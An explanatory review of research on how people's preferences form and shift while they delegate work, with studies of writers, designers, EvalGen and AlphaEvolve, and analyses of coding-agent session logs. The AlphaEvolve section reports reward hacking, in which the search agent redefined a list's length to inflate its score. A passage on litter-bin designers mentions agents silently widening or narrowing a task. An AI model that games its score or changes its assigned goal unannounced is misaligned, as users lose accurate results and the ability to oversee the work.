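In the second experiment, 182 students considered products such as microwaves and bicycles, and half of them had to choose between two. Those who chose then gave somewhat narrower ranges for how much price and other features should matter, but the difference was borderline. They were also answering for the average student rather than themselves.

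The third experiment concerned people's own preferences. Thirty-nine students made twelve choices, each among three microwave ovens, and afterward rated all the ovens. Their picks went against their own later ratings 60% of the time in the first six choices and 49% of the time in the last six. Over the twelve choices, they also chose faster and became more certain about how much each feature mattered.

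A person who picked among three microwave ovens at random would go against the ratings about two thirds of the time, so the students started only slightly better than chance. They still contradicted their own ratings in nearly half of the later choices. Part of the mismatch may not come from unsettled preferences, because people's answers differ between choosing and rating anyway. Practice helps, but a dozen choices are not enough to fully settle people's preferences, even about microwaves.

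### Preferences that shift and then recede

Making a choice can also change a preference temporarily. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to imagine that they were about to graduate and waiting for a job offer. The students rated possible job features from −5 to +5, then chose between two offers. One job came with a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 less than the industry average and offered little holiday. The other paid $800 more than the average and had better holidays, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute.

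Immediately after choosing, the students rated the features again. They thought more highly of what their chosen job offered and less of what the rejected job offered. A student who had taken the better-paid job might mind the cubicle less than before. Averaged over all the features, these ratings favored the chosen job by 0.95 points, compared with 0.26 points for the ratings from before the choice and a week after it combined. A week after the choice, the ratings no longer differed significantly from those at the start.

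A second experiment with 82 students repeated the choice, added another pair of jobs, and took the last ratings within 15 minutes. The shift had already disappeared in three of the four groups formed by the two possible picks in each choice. It remained among those who had picked the better-paid job in the original pair, 63% of the participants in that choice. Simon and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that giving up an office and a short commute for money may have made those students unusually self-conscious about their decision. They also note that the same shift had disappeared within a week in the first experiment.

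They interpret the shift as a way of reaching a hard decision. At first, one job is slightly more attractive than the other, but not by enough for the person to feel comfortable choosing it. While deciding, people inflate the difference until the choice feels clear. Earlier experiments had found that most of this happens before the decision, so it isn't simply an excuse made up afterward. The shifts also amplified people's existing preferences rather than reversing them.

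Hoeffler and Ariely, by contrast, found that choosing makes preferences more stable. Both results can hold if practice in an unfamiliar area teaches people something lasting about how much each feature matters to them, while the extra conviction from a single decision fades. Simon and colleagues expect lasting changes when the features are new to a person, as when buying a first stroller. They also expect a preference to last longer if the person keeps returning to the decision, like a driver who regrets their choice of car whenever they buy petrol.

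### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

Plott, one of the two economists who had tried to make preference reversals disappear, later set out an opposing view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have coherent preferences all along but need to find out what they are. They make mistakes and show biases when a task is unfamiliar, and preference reversals are among these mistakes. With enough practice and enough at stake, they come to make considered choices that reflect what they really wanted.

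Some evidence supports Plott. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews experiments in which inconsistent participants had to make trades that lost them money, as in the money pump. They soon became consistent, and remained so with bets they had not seen before. Another inconsistency is that people tend to demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In a real market for sports cards, this gap was smallest among the most experienced traders.

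Loomes and colleagues doubted that this was enough. In ordinary life, people are rarely penalized within minutes for an inconsistent answer. People in repeated markets also tend to move their valuations toward the prices they have just seen, even when those prices carry no useful information, so their answers may converge because they are copying the market. Loomes and colleagues ran an experiment designed to allow for this, and the gap between buying and selling prices still shrank with practice, but preference reversals did not decrease.

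Even if Plott is right that people have preferences to discover, they may never finish discovering them. In *Preference Discovery* (2019), Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig gave 646 online participants a budget to spend on fictional fruit. Each fruit had a fixed value to the participant, but participants saw only a rough guess of that value until they bought one. Because the experimenters assigned the values, the game tested what would follow if people have hidden preferences, not whether they do.

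Participants changed their minds mostly in the early rounds. Many settled on their choices before trying everything, and kept losing money by missing fruit they would have liked. They corrected guesses that were too high after buying the fruit, but often left guesses that were too low uncorrected because they never bought it. From outside, a person who has stopped exploring looks the same as one who knows what they want. For example, a director who has asked for a formal report every year may like formal reports best, or she may never have read another kind.

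The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took a position between the two camps in emails that Sugden published in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024). Kahneman believed that people who give conflicting answers can sometimes tell which answer is really theirs. He described an informal test with two versions of a question about replacing a theatre ticket, one in which the person has lost the ticket and one in which they have lost money instead. People who answered the lost-ticket version first often refused to buy another, then changed their minds after considering the lost-money version. People who took the questions in the opposite order said they would buy and kept to it. Respondents seemed to recognise the lost-money version as the better guide.

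In other cases Kahneman found no such recognition. Some people gave conflicting answers to the same problem depending on whether it was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. They were "dumbfounded" when they saw the conflict, and neither answer felt more like their own. Sugden doubted that people even have a true self for such answers to express.

The dispute matters less for someone delegating a task than it seems. Under Plott's hypothesis, people need practice, feedback and incentives to discover their preferences, and the director writes only one donor report a year. Even if she has a preference about tone, she probably hasn't discovered it by the time the agent asks. If Plott is right, seeing her conflicting answers side by side should eventually let her say which one is correct. If she is constructing the preference, there may be no correct answer, and she and the agent will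 have to settle for one they have good reasons to choose.

### Which preferences are stable from the start

Many preferences need no construction. People prefer more money to less, and they choose quickly when one option is at least as good in every respect. They are also fairly good at predicting whether they will enjoy something familiar that will happen soon, according to research that Delaney and colleagues cite. The experienced parent had settled her view on strollers before she entered the shop.

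In Simon and colleagues' experiments, the students' choices were consistent with the ratings they had given before seeing either job, and deciding only strengthened the preference they already had. People seem to know fairly reliably whether they want more or less of a familiar feature, such as pay or commuting time, but they are much less sure how much of one they would give up for another. The safety programmes and the bets both required people to make such a trade-off. A complete novice may not even know whether they want more or less of a feature, as with the weight of the stroller.

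By this standard, the director's preference for fiscal years is about as stable as a preference can be. It follows from her wish to match the audited accounts, and it doesn't conflict with anything else she cares about. Her preference about tone is probably less stable, because she has to weigh candour against reassurance in a situation she may not have faced before. A request to keep the report short could reflect either kind of preference. She will certainly prefer ten pages to forty if nothing is lost, but the agent cannot infer which grants she would leave out to shorten the report.

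### Two consequences for delegation

Nearly all of these experiments concern bets, imagined jobs or consumer goods, and most participants were students who answered within an hour or two. None followed a person through a long task. The director has a purpose, knows her donors and will have to live with the result, which may make her answers steadier than a student's price for an imaginary bet. But planning a report involves more trade-offs than choosing a microwave, which may make her answers less steady. The experiments therefore show what can go wrong when an agent asks about preferences, but they don't measure how often it happens.

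So an answer given at the outset may be a product of how the agent asked. Suppose it offers the director a choice between a frank report and a reassuring one. She may well choose the frank one because it is easier to defend, just as saving more lives was. If the agent had instead asked how many of the ten pages should deal with the bad year, she might have said half a page. Both answers would be sincere, but they would lead to different reports. Nobody seems to have tested this with reports, but it is what we would expect from the highway study.

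The agent also can't rely on how confident the director sounds. The students who had faced only easy choices were more confident than those who had faced hard ones, and an opening question that hides the trade-off could have the same effect on her. If the agent asks whether the report should be honest and clear, she will say yes at once, and the agent will have learned almost nothing about what to do with the bad year.

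An answer given partway through the work may not last either. Say the agent shows the director two opening paragraphs. She picks the frank one and adds that she doesn't mind if the largest donor is upset. If she is like Simon and colleagues' students, her choice of paragraph reflects a preference she already had, but deciding has temporarily made her more willing to upset the donor. By the following week she may mind again. If the agent treated her remark as a standing rule and wrote nine more pages based on it, it would be relying on the part of her answer most likely to fade.

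The choice itself is most likely to change when the options were nearly equal to begin with. Once the extra conviction has faded, only the original slight preference remains, and Simon and colleagues suggest that this is one reason people regret decisions. By then the director would also have more information than their students had, because she would be reading an actual report, and judging drafts can change a person's standards for them.

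## How drafts and trial outputs change what people ask for

Suppose the director asks for a frank report, reads the first draft, and then asks for a gentler one. There are at least four possible reasons:

- She described what she wanted badly. She always meant a report that was open about the money and kind about the staff, and "frank" was the wrong word for it.
- She learned something about the task. The draft showed that most of the overspending went on one emergency appeal, which she thinks deserves a sympathetic explanation.
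- She learned something about the agent. When she asks for frank prose it writes harsh prose, so she has to ask for "gentle" to get what she meant by "frank".
- She had no settled view on tone and formed one while reading.

The change in her request looks the same whether she chose the wrong word, the agent understood "frank" differently than she did, or she formed her preference by reading the draft. A better opening question could have caught the badly chosen word, and another agent might have understood "frank" as she did. Her preference was unformed only in the third case. Professional writers and designers revise their aims all the time, and researchers have often watched them do it, but it is harder to establish why.

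### Writers thinking aloud

*Writing as Problem Solving* (Hayes and Flower, 1980) describes several years of research on what people do while they write, using a method called *protocol analysis*. In a typical session, a writer sat in an office with a pencil, paper and a tape recorder, and opened an envelope containing a topic and an intended audience. The writer then worked on an essay for about an hour, saying aloud whatever came to mind. The researchers transcribed the whole tape, including every "um", and searched the transcript, notes and essay for signs of how the writer had worked.

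Writers usually stated their main goals early and divided them into smaller ones, but they did not always keep to these goals. One writer, who had to write about the arguments for and against abortion for a hostile audience, first planned to argue that women are entitled to keep their families small. Midway through the session, she dropped the point because her readers would not agree. Another writer planned to cover three separate subjects: individual freedom, the impact of technology, and attitudes toward scientific analysis. After much work, he saw how they were related and combined them under one heading.

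This happens partly because writers respond to their own text as well as to the assignment. Hayes and Flower count the text produced so far as part of the writer's surroundings, and say it matters more as the work proceeds. A writer they call Wendy reread her first draft and decided that readers could not follow the step from her first sentence to her second. She had started out editing, but to fix the problem she planned and drafted five new sentences, in effect a small essay.

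Hayes and Flower also built a model of the writing process, but they admit that it has no mechanism for changing goals. They assume that trouble organising ideas or putting them into words must feed back into the goals, but say they lack the data to specify how. In a later version, in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes removed several of the original components, including the separate processes for planning and revision. The examples of changed goals come directly from the transcripts, so they do not depend on either version of the model.

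These examples are weak evidence for new preferences, however. The hostile audience was specified in the envelope from the beginning. The writer who dropped the point about family size seems to have changed her plan because she noticed that part of it conflicted with an aim she already had. The writer who combined three subjects had learned something about his material. Neither clearly changed their mind about what the essay should achieve. Both were also writing on an assigned subject, and Hayes and Flower do not report how often goals changed.

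The transcripts suggest that some of what looks like a change of mind when the draft arrives may be thinking the director would otherwise have done while writing. People who write their own reports have many small chances to notice that a plan isn't working. When an agent writes the report, she has none until she sees the draft.

### An architecture student's sketches

Donald Schön studied how professionals think while they work. Schön (1983), in *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, analyses a design review of about twenty minutes between an architecture teacher and a first-year student, whom he calls Quist and Petra. Petra was designing an elementary school for a sloping site and was stuck, because she couldn't make the shape of the building fit the slope. Quist laid tracing paper over her drawings and worked on the problem aloud:

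1. He told her to stop following the slope, which he thought too irregular to build a design around, and to impose a regular geometry on it. Petra had already grouped her classrooms into three L-shapes, and he used those.
2. He set the three L-shapes into the hillside at three levels. The ground drops by up to 15 feet across them, which leaves differences of up to five feet between one level and the next.
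3. Five feet is about as tall as the children get, so he saw that the spaces between levels could become nooks for them.
4. He extended a gallery that Petra had planned as an ordinary passage, so that people could look down from it. The gallery now gave the design its order, and he called it "in a very minor way" the major thing.
5. When they discussed where to put the administration, he rejected one position because it would ruin the whole idea.

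At the start of the review, neither of them had any reason to judge the position of the offices by its effect on the gallery. Twenty minutes later, that effect was a reason to reject a plan. Schön describes this as a conversation in which the situation "talks back". He means that a change to a drawing always has effects the designer did not intend. A good designer notices them, decides whether they are welcome, and may then revise the problem as well as the drawing. In an interview in *Bringing Design to Software*, he describes designers who stop to think after a surprise and end up redefining both their means and their ends.

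Schön and Wiggins, in *Kinds of Seeing in Designing* (1992), return to a step Petra took before the review. She had started with six separate classrooms, found them too small "to do much with", and joined them into the L-shapes to improve the scale. When she looked at the result, she saw that it also put grades one and two together, three and four together, and five and six together, and that it created a space she called a "home base". Schön and Wiggins suggest that from then on she would think twice about any change that spoiled the home base.

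They give two reasons she did not aim for all of this at once. She did not know the change would affect the grouping of grades, and nobody can keep every consideration in mind while drawing. It was easier to work on scale and let the drawing remind her of the rest.

Petra said the grouping of grades was "more what I wanted to do educationally anyway". If we take her at her word, she had this preference before she drew the L-shapes, and Quist could have learned about it by asking which classes should be neighbours. In that case, it was an unstated requirement, and the drawing reminded her of it. The home base is harder to classify, because she may have wanted one all along or started to want one when she saw it. Nobody asked her beforehand, so we can't tell from the transcript. Schön and Wiggins themselves call the evidence of a single protocol slender.

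They also suspect that an experienced architect can consider more of these effects from the start, much as an experienced engineer would expect packages to bunch up in a router. The gallery may have surprised Petra more than it surprised Quist.

### Nine designers and a litter bin

Petra was a beginner, but professionals revise the problem too. Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, gave the same assignment to nine industrial designers with five to twenty years of experience. Each had two and a half hours to produce a concept for a litter disposal system in a new Dutch train while thinking aloud on camera. An experimenter had information sheets on subjects such as materials, the client's views and a passenger survey, and handed one over whenever a designer asked about its subject. Five design teachers later graded the concepts.

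After 26 minutes, one designer considered replacing the bins with a hole in the train's floor. He then remembered that trains already had a disposal system, the toilets. He asked how they worked and was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the rails. He decided to change that as well and began designing a container that sucked in litter and compressed it. He also asked to confer with the railway company about his new interpretation of the assignment. The judges gave his concept the highest score for creativity and the second highest overall.

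Another designer noticed that the brief referred to a litter "system", which seemed to include getting the litter off the train. He expanded the task to cover emptying the bins, then narrowed it again by keeping the existing way of emptying them. Later, short of time, he dropped an idea for building the bin into a seat. His concept received the highest overall score.

Dorst and Cross conclude that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, rather than defining the problem first and then looking for a solution. This process is known as *co-evolution*. A designer notices a pattern in part of the problem and uses it to sketch part of a solution. Working on the sketch changes how the designer sees the problem, which leads to changes in the sketch. This continues until the problem and solution match.

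In their clearest example, several information sheets mentioned newspapers, which made up 40% of the contents of the bins. Passengers left them on luggage racks, and cleaners complained about collecting them. The railway company also wanted to recycle its waste. All nine designers put these facts together, decided to collect newspapers separately, and built their concepts around the idea. All nine thought it was original. In an earlier study with the same assignment, all 21 students had the same idea.

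If 30 out of 30 people reach the same conclusion from the same file, personal taste probably has little to do with it. The designers were learning about the task, and most of what they learned was available before anyone had drawn a bin. The idea of collecting newspapers separately changed how they saw the problem, but an agent with access to all the sheets could presumably have proposed it in its first message to the client, before producing a draft.

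The designers would not own or use the bins, and the railway company did not want anything new just because the designers had changed the assignment. An agent in their position can easily assume, without reporting it, that the task includes the toilets or that it can be reduced to save time. The designer who asked to confer with the railways treated his new goal as a proposal, and an agent should do the same with a goal it has thought of itself.

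### EvalGen and criteria drift

When a language model produces the drafts, the person judging them has not made any of the choices in them. In this situation, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found what they called *criteria drift*, a change in people's standards caused by judging actual outputs. Their paper, *Who Validates the Validators?*, is about developers who build products on language models. These developers cannot read thousands of outputs, so they write automatic checks. Some checks are ordinary code, for example to count words, and others ask a second language model to judge a quality such as politeness.

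Their tool, EvalGen, helps to write the checks:

1. A language model reads the developer's instructions and suggests criteria for a good output. The developer can edit, delete or add to them.
2. The model writes several possible checks for each criterion.
3. While it does so, the developer grades a sample of outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the developer's grades.

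To measure agreement, EvalGen uses two numbers. Coverage, C, is the share of the outputs graded bad that the checks catch. The false failure rate, F, is the share of the outputs graded good that the checks wrongly reject. The tool combines them in an alignment score:

alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

This treats the grades as a fixed standard, but they may change. Suppose a developer grades 20 outputs, 10 good and 10 bad, and a check agrees with every grade, so C is 1, F is 0, and the score is 100%. The developer then relaxes the criterion and regrades six of the bad outputs as good. The unchanged check still catches the four remaining bad outputs, so C stays at 1, but it now rejects 6 of the 16 good ones, so F rises to 0.375 and the score falls to about 77%.

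Shankar and colleagues tested the tool with nine people who had built language-model products in industry, giving each up to 40 minutes. The example task was to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. The instructions included a rule against extracting hashtags. Participants could change the task, and one did.

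While grading, five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, had required that the extracted entities be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that contained an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

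Hashtags caused similar trouble. Some outputs kept "#Nike" from the original tweet, while others listed "Nike". One participant had not considered whether the second version was acceptable, and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it". Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria. One of them found that this helped in putting the criteria into words, but was still among the five participants who changed their criteria later.

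Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. They argue that some criteria depend on the particular outputs a person has seen. For example, the participants relaxed the proper-noun rule to fit what the model had produced.

That change has several possible explanations. The two participants may have decided that an occasional exception did not matter, which would be a new preference. They may have meant "most" from the beginning and written the rule carelessly. Or they may have concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo would never meet the stricter rule, and settled for less. In that case they had learned about the tool, and might have returned to the strict rule with a better model. Everyone started with outputs from the same model, so the study cannot distinguish these explanations.

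An interviewer might have settled part of the hashtag criterion before the session by asking, "If a tweet contains #Nike, should the list include Nike?" One participant wanted Nike without the symbol and might well have said so at once. Another did not want it at all, but refined the criterion to say so only after grading several outputs. The participant who found it hard to know in advance seems to have needed a concrete case, and an invented example might have worked as well as a real output.

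The participants' criteria were probably less stable than they would have been at work, because the participants had no use for a list of entities from tweets. Someone with a real purpose can often use it to answer questions that are a matter of taste to a volunteer. One participant preferred "Nike" to "Nike Shoes", while another was happy with either. A company matching the list against a register of businesses would have a reason to prefer "Nike", and could give that reason at the outset.

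Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because new outputs can always raise new questions, as new cases do for a court. This is plausible for unusual outputs, but 40 minutes is too short to test it. People who choose repeatedly among microwave ovens become somewhat more consistent, and people who grade outputs every day may too. Grades can also hide drift, as when one participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

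### Eleven mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

In a much longer study at Google DeepMind, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe access to AlphaEvolve for three months. AlphaEvolve is an agent that uses language models to repeatedly rewrite a computer program in search of a higher score. The mathematicians chose their own problems, started more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers on their results.

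Take the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. To set up an experiment, a user needs three things:

- **A problem statement** in ordinary language, which describes the goal to the model.
- **A starting program**, usually a simple and poor solution, such as a program that places a few spheres.
- **An evaluation function**, which scores every new program. For this problem it could check that no spheres overlap and return their number. AlphaEvolve cannot modify it.

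A configuration assistant, itself a language model, drafted all three parts of the specification from the user's description. Some users pasted in a detailed account of the problem, but most wrote very little and expected to correct the result. One "deliberately didn't spend too long" deciding what to ask for, because it seemed easier to see what the assistant guessed. Users could then revise the setup by chatting with the assistant or editing it directly.

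In most of the revisions that Bäuerle and colleagues describe, the user still wanted to find the same thing. Before the mathematicians joined, specialists inside the company had worked on kissing numbers in high dimensions, where their goal throughout was to fit as many spheres as possible. They found that AlphaEvolve did badly when they asked directly for the best arrangement of points. It did better when they asked for a search procedure with a time limit and let it improve the procedure and the initial points together.

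Another revision concerned the evaluation function. A mathematician wanted to cut all the edges in a problem with as few hyperplanes as possible (a hyperplane is the equivalent of a flat plane in higher dimensions). The score rewarded only complete solutions, so it did not distinguish near misses from worse failures. The mathematician asked about partial credit, but warned that cutting 99% of the edges was a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions and still favour complete ones.

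Users also had to close loopholes. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve raised its score by creating a new type of list and redefining its length. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system maximises its score without making progress toward the intended goal. The user had never wanted a list with a false length but hadn't thought to forbid it.

Bäuerle and colleagues use the term *intentmaking* for discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with an AI system. It includes *domain experimentation*, in which users learn about the mathematical problem, and *instrument experimentation*, in which they learn how AlphaEvolve behaves, as a laboratory scientist might calibrate a microscope. The researchers do not count how many of the revisions belonged to each.

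Most of their examples concern the tool. Over nine months of developing the interface with colleagues, they saw that users typically began with a clear mathematical objective but were unsure how to define the problem for the system. The mathematicians, too, often knew what result would interest them. One mathematician could see the score approaching the interesting region but doubted that it would ever get there. People in this position have a firm preference but need to learn how to express it as a score.

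One user let an experiment continue to see whether simpler solutions would emerge. A score that rewards only the size of a construction does not capture a wish for simplicity, and a mathematician may not think about simplicity until a thousand-line program produces the best result. But if asked, most mathematicians would presumably say they prefer a solution they can understand.

The mathematicians ran about 209 experiments each on average, or more than two a day, but this doesn't measure how often they changed their minds, because they worked on several problems at once and did not have to pay for computing. Some had trouble remembering how one experiment differed from the next. The study does establish that experts with clear aims and good help did not expect to get a specification right the first time. The people who built the system helped them through an introductory session and a shared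 discussion channel, so users without that help might need even more attempts.

### A cheap test before a costly run

A full AlphaEvolve experiment can take several days and thousands of calls to a language model, so a mistake in the setup can waste a lot of time and computation. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore added a local test stage. Before starting the full search, the user runs the program and evaluation function in a sandbox, a closed environment where errors do no harm, and immediately sees the scores and a picture of the result. A second language model checks the setup for known kinds of reward hacking.

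The mathematicians relied heavily on this stage. They treated the assistant's first setup as disposable, ran a quick test, looked at the resulting picture and corrected whatever was wrong. Many of them did not want to read code, and with the picture they could see that an arrangement of points was wrong without knowing which line of code had caused it.

Such a test can save time even if it rarely finds a problem. If the test takes five minutes and a full run takes two days, or 2,880 minutes, the test saves time on average if it prevents more than one wasted run in 576. The real advantage is smaller because users checked on their experiments and could stop a bad one early, but stopping a run also saves the computing it would have used.

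A short test can reveal only problems that appear quickly. Reward hacks were still common in the full runs, where AlphaEvolve had time to find loopholes that nobody had listed. Users often added an intermediate step in which they launched an exploratory run, watched its progress, and restarted with a modified setup. One mathematician working on a problem about matrices began with many short runs and gradually moved to runs lasting several days. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how well their individual tools worked, and they did not compare users who had the test stage with users who did not.

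For the charity's report, a comparable test would be a finished page on one year's spending. It would show the director the tone, the layout and whether the agent had used fiscal years, but it would expose the problem with the ledgers only if the agent picked the year in which they don't match. So the agent should pick the year most likely to cause trouble, probably the bad year.

### Finding out why a request changed

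All five groups revised what they were trying to produce, which supports the claim that people cannot close every gap before the work begins. The studies give less support to the stronger claim that most of the important gaps cannot be closed in advance. Many of the revisions were repairs or adjustments to a tool, and a good question or a better tool might have prevented them.

An experiment could separate the explanations more cleanly. Researchers would ask people specific questions before the work began, such as "Should the report name the programme that overspent?" They would then show different people different drafts at random, some of them from a more capable agent. The four explanations predict different results:

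| Reason for the change | Would a specific question beforehand have got the later answer? | Would a better agent prevent the change? | Would different drafts lead people to want different things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor first statement | Yes | Only if it guessed what the person meant | No, though some drafts would expose the problem sooner |
| Learning about the task | Only if someone already knew the relevant fact | Only if it found the fact and reported it first | Yes, if they revealed different facts |
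| Learning about the agent | Often | Yes | No, but people might phrase their requests differently |
| New preference | Not reliably | No | Yes, even if the facts were the same |

Laboratory studies of choice have used parts of this design by asking people to rate the features of a job before they saw any offers. The EvalGen study is the closest match among those described here, because most participants approved a set of criteria before they graded anything. But those criteria were general rules, such as one about proper nouns, rather than answers to specific questions, and the researchers did not vary the outputs to see whether the criteria would change too.

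An agent that works for the director repeatedly can collect some of this evidence itself. If she asks for fiscal years after every first draft, the agent should start using them in the first draft. If she asks for gentler prose from this agent but not from her human staff, the agent is probably misreading "frank". If she asks for a frank report one year and a gentle one the next, and changes her mind both times after reading the draft, the agent should write a page and let her read it, because another question about tone is unlikely to help.

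## How often requirements arrive late in real coding work

An agent that works repeatedly for the same person can learn which requirements often arrive late. In programming, researchers can look for these requirements across thousands of people, because coding agents keep transcripts and some developers publish theirs with the code. A *session* in these transcripts is one conversation between a developer and an agent. It usually contains several runs, each starting with a message from the developer.

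### Tasks reconstructed from transcripts

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, the source of the 87.6% figure for tasks that draw on something after the opening message, describes a system called SessionFarmer. It turns old sessions into test tasks for coding agents, mostly with the help of language models:

1. It groups commits (saved changes to a project's code) that lie within 24 hours of each other and share a session, and discards sessions that contributed nothing to the code.
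2. It divides each group into episodes, each with a single engineering goal.
3. It writes out the requirements still in force at the end of the episode, and cites the developer's messages that support each one.

A task counts toward the 87.6% if at least one of its requirements cites a message after the first. Of the 298 tasks, 242 come from public projects and 56 from one company's internal software.

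The headline figure counts tasks with at least one late requirement, so a task with many requirements can qualify because of a single late one. The tasks whose requirements the researchers counted had more than ten each on average. If a task has ten requirements and each has an independent 19% chance of being late, the chance that at least one is late is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. So the headline figure could be true even if four fifths of all requirements arrived at the start.

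The tasks are also larger than average. SessionFarmer keeps only episodes that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines of code, not counting tests. This leaves out small fixes, which a developer can often describe in one message.

The count also depends on where an episode ends. If a developer finishes a page and then asks for a search box, the search box is a late requirement if it serves the same goal as the page, and a new task if it doesn't. SessionFarmer asks a model to mark the episode boundaries twice and keeps an episode only if it is identical in both attempts. Of the 515 episodes proposed, 159 appeared in only one attempt. Four engineers who had written the company's code accepted the boundaries in 94.6% of their reviews, but they saw only episodes that had passed this check.

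Late requirements can also come from the agent's own suggestions. One public task began with a request to "think harder about the posts page" of a website. The agent found a fault in the page numbering and suggested improvements to links, translations and page descriptions. The developer replied "fix them all", which became six requirements. The developer presumably didn't know about the fault beforehand, so couldn't have been expected to mention it in the first message. This is also an example of good delegation, because the agent looked first, proposed changes and got approval before making them.

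### How much the first message covers

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring how many requirements arrive late. The researchers had a model write out a task's requirements from the first message alone, from the first session, or from the full record. They then checked each version against an independent list:

| What the model could read | Requirements fully covered, 34 tasks with several sessions | Requirements fully covered, 20 tasks with one session |
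|---|---|---|
| First message | 26% | 49% |
| First session | 54% | 78% (the full record) |
| Full record | 75% | 78% |

Even the full record falls well short of 100%, partly because the grading was strict and partly because the list included requests unrelated to changing code. The first message should therefore be compared with the full record. With single-session tasks weighted at 86%, their share of the public set, the first message covers about 46% of the requirements and the full record about 78%. About two fifths of what the model could recover therefore came after the first message.

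This estimate is rough because it comes from only 54 tasks, but it is more useful than the 87.6% figure for judging how much an opening specification contains. Most substantial tasks have some late requirement, but the first message usually includes much of what the developer ends up wanting.

In the tasks with several sessions, 33 of the 40 later sessions substantively changed the requirements. A model labelled what each session did, and could give one session several labels. Of the 76 labels, 36.8% were for adding a new behaviour or outcome, 27.6% for modifying or replacing an earlier requirement, 18.4% for clarifying a condition or constraint, and 11.9% for only implementing, confirming or carrying over an existing plan.

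A second model checked nine of the sessions and agreed that all nine contained new information about the requirements, but it chose the same set of labels for only four. The figure of 33 out of 40 is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by label. But it comes from the 14% of public tasks that took more than one session, where changes are presumably most likely.

An early question might have brought out the requirements that developers later added or clarified. When a developer replaced a requirement, though, they had already given a different answer. They may not have formed a preference at that point, but they may also have worded the first requirement badly or since learned something about the code.

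Late requirements involved more than finishing touches. When a larger share of the requirements came up in later sessions, a larger share of the code also tended to be written in those sessions (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

### Pushback and changes of goal

SessionFarmer's public tasks come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger collection of almost 18,000 sessions containing more than 229,000 messages. The sessions come from developers who work on public projects and installed a logging tool called Entire. A language model judged whether each message pushed back against what the agent had just done. In sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, developers pushed back after about 46% of runs and interrupted 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%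 of runs.

The 46% is not a rate of late requirements. Pushback includes reports that something doesn't work, which are usually about plain errors, and corrections, which can come from a developer who changes a requirement or one who repeats a requirement the agent ignored. It also excludes some messages that could be late requirements, since the classifier's instructions list "good, also add unit tests" and "change the button color to blue" as examples of normal progress. On 100 messages labelled by people, the classifier correctly distinguished pushback from everything else 79% of the time.

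The two datasets together show that some late requirements arrive without pushback. Among the public SessionFarmer tasks with pushback labels, 62 had no pushback in the messages selected for the task. But at most 37 of all 298 tasks lack a late requirement, so at least 25 of those 62 had one that the developer added or approved.

Baumann and colleagues also used a model to classify whole sessions by the user's behaviour. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and 8.0% of other sessions. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the details. This type accounted for 36.7% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code.

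Late requirements therefore seldom change what the whole task is for. This is weaker evidence about unformed preferences than it may seem, because people can be unsure about details while having a stable goal. The charity director who asks for a frank report and then wants a gentler one would probably count as a nitpicker, since both times she wants a report on five years of spending. The classifier is also instructed to look for a pattern across the session and not to put too much weight on one incident. Its labels matched human labels 69% of the time.

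In 14.7% of the runs that users interrupted, the agent's last step was to leave planning mode with a finished plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of agents' actions overall. Some of these interruptions may just be the software's way of recording that a user declined a plan. Either way, seeing a plan seems to prompt users to make corrections before the agent has written any code.

### Sessions inside code editors

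Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used chat assistants built into code editors. The transcripts come from SpecStory, a separate tool that saves conversations in the project's folder. The researchers call the usual pattern "progressive specification", in which a developer's first message outlines the task and later messages increasingly respond to what the assistant produced or what went wrong.

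But most of these sessions were short. Only 4,864 (42%) contained four or more messages whose intent the researchers could classify. Developers also opened new sessions to continue old tasks, partly to give the assistant a fresh start. A late requirement can therefore appear in the first message of a session, and anyone counting within single sessions would miss it. SessionFarmer avoids this by joining sessions with the same goal.

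About two thirds of the projects had a single contributor, and most were new. A person building their own application can decide what it should do while they build it. A contractor working from a client's brief has less freedom to do this, so these sessions may contain more late changes of preference than paid work does.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the larger study of 20,574 sessions, has the same lead author. Tang and colleagues attributed about one episode for every eight sessions to an underspecified instruction, which seems very low beside the pushback rate in SWE-chat. SWE-chat averages about 13 messages per session, so a pushback rate of 46% implies about six pushbacks per session, while Tang and colleagues found fewer than one misalignment episode per session.

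Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. A developer's three objections to the same mistake count as three pushbacks but one episode. Tang and colleagues also discarded 46% of the candidate episodes in a second check for lack of evidence. Their sessions were shorter too, with a median of three developer messages in code editors and five in Claude Code.

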